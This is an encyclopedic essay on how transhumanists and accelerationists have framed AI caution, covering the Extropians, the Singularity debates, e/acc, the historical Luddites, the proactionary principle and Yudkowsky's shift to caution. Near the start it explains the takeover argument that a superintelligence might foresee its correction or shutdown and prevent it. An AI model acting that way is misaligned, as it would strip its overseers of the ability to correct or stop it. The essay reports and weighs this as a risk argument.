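# How transhumanists and accelerationists have framed caution about AI, and what this did to the safety debate

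## Transhumanists, accelerationists and the word "Luddite"

AI safety is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. Several of its founders were transhumanists. They believed that people should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human bodies and minds, and they expected AI to help. Some of the field's fiercest critics come from the same circles. Others come from accelerationism, a family of views holding that societies should speed up technological and economic change. These critics often call people who ask for caution "Luddites", after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

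The basic worry is that engineers cannot write down everything people care about, so an AI system may end up with a different objective from the one they meant. With a weak system, they notice the mistake and correct it. A superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, might foresee the correction and prevent it, since being switched off or altered would get in the way of almost any objective. Such a system could harm people without hating them. The stock example is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which treats people as a supply of atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Cosmos-Politanism*, by the political theorists Bell and Taillandier, summarises him as arguing that uncontrolled development could threaten both human survival and the variety of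 human values. Bostrom calls dangers on this scale "existential risks", meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People dispute nearly every step of the argument, including whether such systems will have stable aims at all and whether engineers could fix faults as they go.

### Transhumanism, the Singularity and the Extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, though Bell and Taillandier trace the programme to British socialist scientists of the 1920s who hoped to take charge of human evolution. The philosopher Max More later defined it as a philosophy of life, a movement and a field of study, and he included the "potential dangers" of the new technologies in that field. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* replies that More underplays transhumanists' faith that the benefits will outweigh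 the dangers, and that an inquiry that found the dangers greater would seem to break with the ideology. This would make a cautious transhumanist close to a contradiction, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's career. He kept the goal of a posthuman future and argued that a catastrophe on the way was the main thing that could spoil it.

More was at the centre of the Extropians, a libertarian-leaning circle of transhumanists. In 1988 he and Tom W. Bell, a fellow student at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. *The Subculture* dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1990, and describes the members' private handshake and their habit of taking new names (More had been Max O'Connor). The institute's email list mattered more than the magazine or the institute itself. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More said its participants included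 the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then enthusiastic about superintelligence and later became the best-known advocate of stopping it. In the same comment, More mentioned his own "proactionary principle", which makes the freedom to innovate the default.

Early transhumanists agreed on the future they wanted but disagreed about who could block a particular way of reaching it. Most Extropians, Bell and Taillandier report, wanted private contracts to replace the state altogether. In 1998 a group that included Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other politics. By 2002 Bostrom was arguing that governments had to coordinate against existential risks, because people cannot learn by trial and error from a technology that destroys the species, and because markets will not pay for protection whose benefit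 lies in the far future. Max More rejected the state unconditionally. The dispute over control therefore began before any AI was capable enough to need controlling. A reader of the Extropians' mailing list archive writes in *A double feature on the extropians* of being surprised at how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk had already taken place there.

Much of that argument concerned the Singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge set out the idea in a 1993 essay, and the list discussed it for two weeks in September 1998. Participants often said that we would understand posthumans as little as ants understand us. Finney (1998), in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, pointed out that insects do model humans well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly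 that flees a large animal has made a correct prediction, and humans might be able to make similar predictions about their successors.

Hanson asked why anyone should expect a sudden leap. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, he wrote, while a century of faster computers had barely changed its pace. Vinge answered by reducing his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and once it existed, progress would become qualitatively harder to understand than any before. He allowed for a "hard" (sudden) takeoff, a "soft" (gradual) one, or none. Hanson gave up in some exasperation, saying that "singularity" seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. He had a point, since Vinge himself said that his claim left the shape of the posthuman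 world entirely open. A person could accept the whole claim and either look forward to the event or dread it.

Some of the same people took up the subject again in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author considers himself firmly pro-AI, More stressed that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help, while Yudkowsky held that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, said they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but added that they were "not aligned".

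### Accelerationism from Warwick to Silicon Valley

Accelerationism has a separate origin. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land taught at the University of Warwick in England, where he and a group called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit wrote about capitalism and computing as one self-reinforcing process that humans did not steer and should not try to stop. Benjamin Noys, a critic of these ideas, later gave them the name. In the 2010s some writers on the left adopted it for a programme to get beyond capitalism through automation, while Land moved to the far right.

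The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes Silicon Valley after the American election of 2016, when public anger at technology companies led some of their staff and founders to turn to books. One faction turned to Land and to the blogger Mencius Moldbug, an advocate of monarchy. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos", announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement for the fastest possible AI development. (*Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon.) The name mocks effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, which supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. It is unclear how much Land influenced e/acc. The writer of the announcement described it as half a joke, and an informal poll of followers split about evenly between left and right, which would not be expected of Land's disciples.

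### What the Luddites broke, and why

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, most intensively in the first two years. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably fictional apprentice said to have smashed knitting frames in 1779. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* begins its sequence of events in February 1811, when knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, entered workshops, took the jack-wires out of the frames without breaking them, and left the wires in local churches as hostages. They demanded fair prices for their work, the hiring of properly apprenticed men, payment in cash instead of goods, and an end to cheap "cut-up" stockings made on larger frames. The employers did not give way, and on 11 March the knitters destroyed about 60 frames. That November a group stormed the house of a hosier at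 Bulwell. One of them was shot dead. The others got in and left the standard frames alone but smashed every wide frame, the kind that allowed employers to replace men with cheaper female labour.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, gave machine-breaking of this kind its best-known description, "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters were scattered through villages, had no strike funds and often rented their frames from the firms they were fighting. A strike was hard to organise and easy to undercut, but breaking the frames stopped anyone from working on them. Hobsbawm found that miners and weavers had used the same method throughout the eighteenth century, destroying old equipment, raw wool and even haystacks, and he concluded that the Midland Luddites were not hostile to machines as such. On a Murray State University web page, Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings,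 also points to the loss of export markets in the war with France and the price of food, and doubts that machinery was even the main threat.

Hobsbawm's account fits the North less well. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that did their job, and in Lancashire crowds attacked power looms. Hobsbawm granted that this was real opposition to new machines, but argued that people were still opposing the threat to their livelihood. He noted that earlier Lancashire rioters had spared small spinning jennies and destroyed the large ones that only a factory could use. The northern Luddites do seem to have wanted particular machines gone, and to have had good reason to fear them. Hobsbawm wrote openly in defence of the labour movement, which might make a reader wary, but Griffin, working with decades of later research, also finds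 that machine-breakers tended to oppose what machinery did to work and social relations, and seldom opposed innovation itself.

The campaign was violent on both sides. After two Luddites died in a failed assault on Rawfolds mill in April 1812, croppers murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament had already raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. The government sent some 12,000 troops. The authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York and eight at Lancaster, according to the BBC's *Are you a Luddite?* Organised machine-breaking in the clothing trades soon ended. According to National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, the number of British handloom weavers fell from 250,000 around 1800 to 7,000 sixty years later.

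"Luddite" became a general insult long after the rebellion was defeated. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the rebellion, told NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that prosecutors painted the Luddites as backward from the first day and that business interests found the picture useful. Yet *Luddite* (2025), a history of the word, reports that for more than a century people used it rarely and only for the historical rioters. Its earliest example of the general sense comes from a *Houston Chronicle* column of February 1947: "I'm not suggesting that we assume a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy". This predates the 1970 origin that the BBC gives, following the Oxford English Dictionary. The columnist disowned the word before asking for more regard to social consequences. Computers later gave people a new reason to use the word, and Google's count of printed books shows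 roughly a 300-fold rise in its use between 1960 and 2000, though errors in the data make the figure approximate.

### Framing, and three uses of a label

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations seem central and others irrelevant or disreputable. It doesn't require saying anything false. For example, presenting a proposal to delay a powerful AI system as a safety test directs attention to what could go wrong and how people would detect it, while presenting it as Luddism directs attention to the benefits of past inventions and the character of the person proposing the delay.

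The word "Luddite" can be shorthand for an argument. NPR quotes David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, who called the idea that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea" and said events were disproving it daily. That is a claim about employment, which anyone can check against the figures. It has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence, though people tend to use the same word for that concern too.

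People also use labels to discredit a speaker. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 "Luddite Award" to the scientists and public figures who had warned about AI, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* attacked this as "ad hominem labeling" and argued that if the warnings were wrong, ITIF should have shown where. It also says the awards had attracted little notice, so they are better evidence that ITIF meant to shame these people than that it succeeded.

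These labels also show friends which side a person is on, whether or not they persuade an opponent. The New Atlantis describes investors and founders who put "e/acc" beside their names online as a sign of solidarity and call the other side "decels", short for decelerationists. "Luddite" now works the same way for some critics of the technology industry, who proudly apply it to themselves. Fortune (2023) reports that the psychologist Chellis Glendinning was drafting a neo-Luddite manifesto as early as 1990.

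One remark can do all of this at once, which makes the effects of labels hard to measure. A researcher may stop mentioning a worry about AI because somebody answered it, or because she still holds it but fears ridicule. Only the second is an effect of the label, but the two look alike from outside.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Bell start *Extropy* magazine | Bell and Taillandier |
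| 1990 | Glendinning publishes "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" | Fortune |
| 1993 | Vinge publishes his essay on the Singularity | Finney |
| 1998 | Bostrom and others found the World Transhumanist Association | Bell and Taillandier |
| 2005 | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turns to the risks of AI | The New Atlantis |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Bell and Taillandier |
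| By February 2016 | ITIF names people who warn about AI as its leading "Luddites" of 2015 | ACM Ubiquity |
| May 2022 | "Beff Jezos" announces effective accelerationism | The New Atlantis |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI's ChatGPT brings AI, and the dispute over its dangers, to the general public | The New Atlantis |
| March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asks laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months | The New Atlantis |
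| May 2023 | Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | The New Atlantis |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears | Mindplex |
| January 2026 | More, Vita-More, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the Extropians list, debate AI online | Mindplex |
| June 2026 | New York moves closer to a legal pause on new data centres | NPR |

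## The transhumanist case for speed

Transhumanists who want technology to move faster argue that holding it back is also dangerous, and that people overlook this danger because its victims die of familiar causes such as cancer and old age. They rarely claim that the technology itself is safe. Max More and other Extropians developed this argument between the mid-1990s and 2005, mostly about medicine and biotechnology, and More still makes the same argument about AI.

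### The Extropian principles

In July 1996 More posted *The Extropian Principles* to the Extropians' mailing list. The statement (More, 1996) named five shared attitudes: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Boundless expansion included an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political as well as biological limits. Spontaneous order meant that markets and other decentralised systems organise a society better than planners do. More wrote that Extropians "vigorously resist" people who use state power to impose their own judgments about the safety of self-experimentation. On this view, someone who wants to try an untested drug should weigh the risk and accept the result.

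That is easiest to defend when people take risks only for themselves, and More had less to say about technologies that endanger bystanders. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but immediately called timidity unworthy and recommended "surging ahead". *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), a revised version with seven principles, kept both phrases. It replaced spontaneous order with "open society" and described Extropians as "radical in intent but cautious in approach" because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. More was writing about social reform there, but the same reasoning could apply to a powerful machine.

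### The proactionary principle

In 2004 the Extropy Institute held a "Vital Progress Summit", whose keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, used their discussions to draft seven rules for deciding whether to restrict a technology. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) recommended the draft to supporters of longer lives as an answer to "luddite groups" and other opponents of medical biotechnology. By July 2005 More had expanded it. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) announces nine rules and lists ten:

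1. Freedom to innovate: whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
2. Objectivity: decide by an explicit procedure, using disinterested experts and a devil's advocate.
3. Comprehensiveness: consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology.
4. Openness: take account of everyone whom the decision might affect, and let them contribute.
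5. Simplicity: use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. Triage: deal with known and proven threats to health and the environment before hypothetical ones.
7. Symmetrical treatment: judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
8. Proportionality: consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, make allowance for people's ability to adapt, and keep the restriction in proportion.
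9. Prioritisation: put threats to intelligent life before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible harm before passing harm.
10. Renewal: set a trigger for looking at the decision again.

More wanted these rules to replace the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain in some form. The version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998 calls for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even before scientists have established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. More objected that people who apply the principle imagine the worst outcome of acting and assume that refraining does no harm. He also complained that the principle makes innovators look reckless and "environmental activists and Luddites" look like the public's protectors.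 More (2006) added that it rules out trade-offs, such as a poor country's decision to accept some environmental damage for the sake of growth. His criticism fits the Wingspread text better than the Rio Declaration of 1992, which applies only to serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures.

Golden rice, which scientists engineered to contain vitamin A, shows how the rules differ. A 1999 newspaper headline described it as coming "someday", "unless the Luddites win". Under the Wingspread rule, moving genes between species is a possible threat to the environment, so the developers would have to show that the rice was safe before farmers could plant it. Nobody would have to consider the harm to children who went without it. Under More's rules, opponents would have to show that serious harm was likely, and vitamin A deficiency would take priority because it is a proven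 threat that blinds and kills children. If there were good evidence that the new genes could spread to wild plants, a regulator might require a gap between fields and review the requirement after a few harvests. A regulator following the Rio text could reach a similar decision.

Golden rice is a favourable case for More, because the benefit is definite and people would probably notice any damage while it was still local. His rules give a less clear answer about superintelligence. Triage and the preference for addressing immediate, certain threats count against restricting it, while the preference for preventing irreversible harm, such as extinction, counts in favour of restricting it. The answer depends on whether the probability of extinction is "significant", and More gave no number. Someone who put it at 10% could defend a pause under his rules, but would have to prove the estimate first.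 Since no one can test that estimate in advance, the outcome may well depend on who has the burden of proof.

### The deaths nobody counts

The claim that restrictions kill people rests mainly on the history of drug approval. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962. By 1967 the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) average review time for new drugs had risen from seven months to thirty, according to *Deadly Overcaution* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington lobby group that opposes much regulation.

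A drug regulator can approve a harmful drug or withhold a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that only the first mistake gets corrected. When an approved drug injures people, doctors can identify the victims and the agency can withdraw it. But when a patient dies because a drug is still under review, the death looks like any other death from the disease, and nobody learns from it. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to delay too long.

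Defenders of slow drug approval usually cite thalidomide, which caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the manufacturer had given away a small amount. In Read the Sequences' *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky, who grew up enthusiastic about technology, weighs this case against the useful drugs that arrived late. He relays an estimate that the FDA's longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000.

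Yudkowsky does not name his source, but the numbers closely match those in a 1985 study by Dale Gieringer, who gave them per decade. The annual version is therefore probably ten times too high. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which argues for less regulation, cites Gieringer for a total in the hundreds of thousands of lives lost to delay after 1962. Spread over the 23 years to 1985, that is between about 4,000 and 40,000 a year, which is also hard to reconcile with 120,000. The error does not change the ratio. In both versions, delay kills at least four times as many people as it saves. But the estimate compares a slow regulator with faster ones abroad, so it is evidence for quicker approval but not for abolishing approval.

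Estimates for single drugs are also open to question. Misoprostol prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. The FDA approved it in December 1988, but some other countries had it as early as 1985. Econlib (2017) reports a calculation by Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute that the drug would have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives a year. Kazman, whom More also cites, started from the FDA's estimates, but he was an advocate. His result also assumes that doctors would have prescribed the new drug widely and that deaths would have fallen in proportion to ulcers.

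Better evidence comes from laws under which drug companies paid the FDA fees in return for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, by Tomas Philipson and three other economists, estimated that these laws made consumers better off by $5 billion to $19 billion. The economists put the possible harm at no more than about 56,000 life-years, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. At $100,000 per life-year, a common round figure, that would be $5.6 billion, near the bottom of the range of benefits. The faster reviews seem to have been worth it, though by a less certain margin than Yudkowsky's figures suggest. The economists warned that their method lumped all kinds of drugs together and rested on several assumptions. The digest adds that the evidence about the FDA's own policies would be too thin to get a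 drug approved.

People still make this argument. Macias (2026), in *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*, quotes Philipson as saying that approval takes about a decade and that most of that time is spent testing whether a drug works, not whether it is safe. If he is right, the drug figures are a poor guide to the harm done by safety testing alone. But they do show that a delay can kill many people without causing a scandal, and that much of the argument can apply to any technology that would cure disease, including AI.

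### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

In April 2000, the transhumanists had to defend their case against a leader of the computer industry. Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which he had co-founded, and had written much of the software behind the early internet. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of atoms) and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or germ can spread from a single accident. He also thought that small groups could build such things from knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030.

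Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties later extended to other countries. He admitted that inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, which would weaken protections for privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath and report violations.

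After describing his career, Joy added, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite". He had read a passage in one of Kurzweil's books by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people in a campaign against industrial society. Kaczynski predicted in it that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that they could not switch them off. Joy considered Kaczynski a Luddite but said that calling him one did not refute his argument.

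In May 2000, Max More replied in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". Six billion people would never agree to forgo such large medical and military advantages, he wrote, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He argued that if only the responsible developers stopped, the technology would be left to the others, and that a coercive ban would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. He accepted that a runaway superintelligence was a real danger, and wanted open societies to work faster on ways to limit it.

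Kurzweil (2000) was more conciliatory in *Promise and Peril*, saying that he shared Joy's worries and often defended their plausibility against sceptics. He disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it grew out of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller. Banning the whole field would drive it underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. In later writing he added that a complete ban would require a totalitarian state. He instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the wild, together with regulators and some police surveillance.

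Kurzweil cited computer viruses as an encouraging example. People had feared that they would destroy computer networks, but defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the networks' benefit. He conceded that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but argued that people would respond much more forcefully to something that did. A stronger response would help only if there were time for it. Programmers built their defences by studying attacks that had already succeeded, and a first attack by a lethal self-copying machine might leave less chance to learn from it.

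In October 2005 the two men published a joint article in the *New York Times*, *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed some 50 million people in 1918, and Kurzweil and Joy objected to the American government putting its genome online. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for international agreements to limit such releases and for a new "Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Kurzweil's support for limits on a specific piece of knowledge was in line with what he had written in 2000. Joy had moved further, since in 2000 he had dismissed defensive shields as unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. They agreed about one virus genome, which is easy to identify and has few uses that require publishing it to everybody, but this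 did not settle what to do about research that is both useful and dangerous.

### Living long enough

Many transhumanists have a personal stake in avoiding delay. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom mentions people who look after their health, or arrange to have their bodies frozen after death, to last until technology can help them. Joy quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis: "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it".

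If treatments to stop ageing were due in thirty years and a slowdown postponed them by ten, a person of 50 who expects to reach 80 but not 90 would miss them and lose a much longer life, though most people would regard the delay as ten more years of an old problem. The date matters far less to someone aged 20, or to anyone who trusts cryonics to work. Writers have since tried to calculate how much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting to avoid such a delay, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

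More thought that the same reasoning applied to everyone. In his Extropy Institute essay he called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and said that people tolerate it only because it has always seemed inevitable. He accused Joy of being willing to let billions die of diseases that the new technologies could cure. He also said that "mere survival" was not enough for him, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve humanity's chances. Better forecasts cannot settle that claim. A reader who cares mainly about people now alive could accept everything More says about ageing and still reject that claim, since extinction would kill the same people sooner.

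Kurzweil did not sign the pause letter of March 2023. He objected that its threshold, systems "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague and that those who paused might fall behind those who did not. He wanted narrower safety measures that would leave medical research alone. He had made similar arguments against Joy. More, too, still began his argument with deaths from ageing when he debated Yudkowsky in January 2026. But much had changed since 2000, when More wrote that the prospect of AI seemed to move further away with every step towards it. At that time, a promise to develop safeguards along the way could assume a good deal of time.

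### Mistakes without survivors

The case for speed relies on the record of past inventions. People feared many of them, some of the fears were justified, and societies fixed the problems and came out ahead. Econlib (2007) recommended the proactionary principle alongside "blanket skepticism" about supposedly impending disasters. But the record can contain only mistakes that somebody survived, because a species that destroyed itself would leave no historians. The record would therefore look much the same whether or not a fatal mistake lay ahead. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the writer Jerry Pournelle's image of a person in space who will die if they seal a pressure suit carelessly just once. Pournelle's book *A Step Farther Out* was on the Extropians' reading list.

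This objection reverses the logic of the drug case. There is good reason to lean towards approving a drug, because a wrong approval corrects itself and a wrong delay does not. But if releasing a superintelligence could kill everyone, nobody could correct a wrong release. Developers who waited unnecessarily could still go ahead later, though too late for the people who had died in the meantime. More's advice to learn "by acting" assumes that people would survive their mistakes.

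Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white and some grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An essay by Human Progress responds with the physicist David Deutsch's argument that each white ball also removes some of the black ones. Knowledge protects people from cold, famine and disease, and in time it could protect them from an asteroid like the one that wiped out about 76 per cent of species 66 million years ago. A society that stopped learning would eventually meet a danger it could not handle. The essay suggests that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could probably also prevent countless other disasters.

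Deutsch's argument is persuasive against stopping for good but much weaker against a ten-year pause, because the chance of a disaster like an asteroid strike in any given decade is tiny. It also doesn't settle which technologies to develop first. People might do better to learn how to control a powerful AI before building one, since it can protect them from other dangers only if they survive its arrival.

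More instead denied that there would be one decisive moment. He expected people to absorb advances in computing step by step, connecting machines to their bodies and institutions until people and machines were no longer rivals. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because it demands little and might avert eternal damnation. More objected that Joy had assumed relinquishment would require little sacrifice and would work. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero. His reply is strong against a permanent ban on whole fields of science, which is roughly what Joy had proposed. Its strength against a shorter or narrower restriction depends on how far other developers would comply, and on whether machines improve slowly enough for people to absorb the changes.

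## The transhumanist case for caution

Eliezer Yudkowsky spent the late 1990s trying to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible. At the end of 2002 he concluded that he had no idea how to build one safely and ought to stop. He still wanted much the same future, but had come to believe that a single mistake could destroy it. Nick Bostrom, who also hoped for that future, had urged precautions from early on and gave this position much of its vocabulary.

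### Full speed

In *Sites* (1996), Yudkowsky, then 17, announced new web pages to the Extropians' mailing list. One offered an "interim meaning of life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

He reconstructed his reasoning years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had argued that nobody knows whether life has a meaning, but if it has none, no choice is better than any other, so a person deciding what to do can ignore that possibility. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to agree on it, and a smarter mind should be able to find it. He could then answer the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity by saying that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong and the objection had no force. The argument assumes that any mind that discovers what is right will also want to do it.

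Yudkowsky warns that he does not trust his memory of these ideas, but the list's archive shows that he defended something very close to them in December 1998. Bostrom had pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked. He wrote that a superintelligence would probably know what humans meant by "good", but that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on its motives. He therefore argued that its builders should give it a strong desire to protect human survival. He also wanted them to take as many precautions as they had time for.

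Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. He argued that a machine with a slightly faulty definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever in an unbearable state they could not leave. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead, and thought it would be immoral to ensure it was kind to humans. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck and said that people who tried to slow it would only get run over. Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that in that case they should climb aboard while it was still moving slowly and "try to get into the driver's seat". He suggested safeguards, such as a rule that let people overrule the machine by democratic decision. He added that he would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because we want to survive.

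Later arguments for AI safety borrow from both men. Bostrom was right that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, and Yudkowsky was right that a small error in writing down a value could have terrible results. If both are true, a machine will not acquire good aims just by being clever, and its builders may fail to give it any, though neither man drew that conclusion in 1998.

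### The nanotechnology debate

Yudkowsky had by then seen that a technology could cause human extinction. His September 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia* describes how he came to see this. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to divide people into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines. He despised a third group even more, the "pretenders to Deep Wisdom", who solemnly said that technology has risks as well as benefits, and who set up committees. He assumed that they wanted either applause or a way to regulate technology out of existence, so being cautious himself "felt like joining" them.

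In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky debated other technophiles who argued that people could easily defend themselves against molecular nanotechnology, for example with walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had been stronger than defence since 1945, and that programmers could not even secure computer networks, where they controlled every bit. By the end, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

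Yudkowsky still decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", as he had already planned, but now to get superintelligence before anyone had nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI and said that 2005 would be better. Programmers around the world would develop it openly, as they had developed Linux. He expected opposition and told supporters to be ready to fight or evade AI regulation, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He counted the extinction of life on Earth as failure, but thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause and AI the remedy.

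*Raised in Technophilia* is a recollection, written ten years after the events by a man who wanted to draw lessons from them. Documents from the time support its main story, that he wanted speed, feared nanotechnology, and thought delay would make things worse. They are weaker evidence about why he resisted caution. The 1999 plan sorts the public into technophiles and "citadels of technophobia", and says some people will probably be hostile because they have watched *Star Trek*, so he certainly habitually dismissed critics by type. But he also had an argument for speed, and someone with no feelings for or against committees might have accepted it if nanotechnology really had been about to arrive.

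### The reversal

Between 2000 and 2002 Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger but kept his strategy. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which planned to build a self-improving AI. He began to work out how to give such a machine a morality, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described a design for a benevolent one. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he thought of this work as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. That made it easier to admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without ever rethinking his strategy. He gave up the open-source project but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. When doubts arose, he went back to the standard arguments against relinquishment,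 which More and Kurzweil had just used against Joy.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else if anyone had carried them out. That was when "my childhood technophilia finally broke". He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the Singularity itself could not go wrong. He now thought that even the most careful project, with the best arguments for taking a risk, could kill everyone if the people running it were wrong about how minds work. He also describes how much standing researchers lost by admitting they were not ready to write code.

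Yudkowsky's new rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. Like the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is the reverse of More's proactionary principle. But Yudkowsky applied the rule to only one invention and still rejected it as a general rule.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building a powerful one, so anyone who solved friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people working without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that arriving sooner was pointless unless the plan led somewhere good, and that a project which left out the safety work was "just working for destruction". The reply gives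 a good reason not to build a dangerous machine oneself, but it doesn't address Legg's point that somebody else might build one. Yudkowsky had decided only what he would do himself, and a policy for everyone would also need a way to stop other people.

### Bostrom's definition and the order of inventions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes his definition of a risk that would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The world wars and the influenza of 1918 do not qualify, because humanity recovered from them. The chapter objects that this threshold is needlessly high and pushes enormous suffering into a lesser category.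 The objection has some force if the categories rank what deserves attention, and Bostrom partly used them that way. But the definition also identifies the cases in which a society cannot learn from its mistake, and a lower threshold would not do that.

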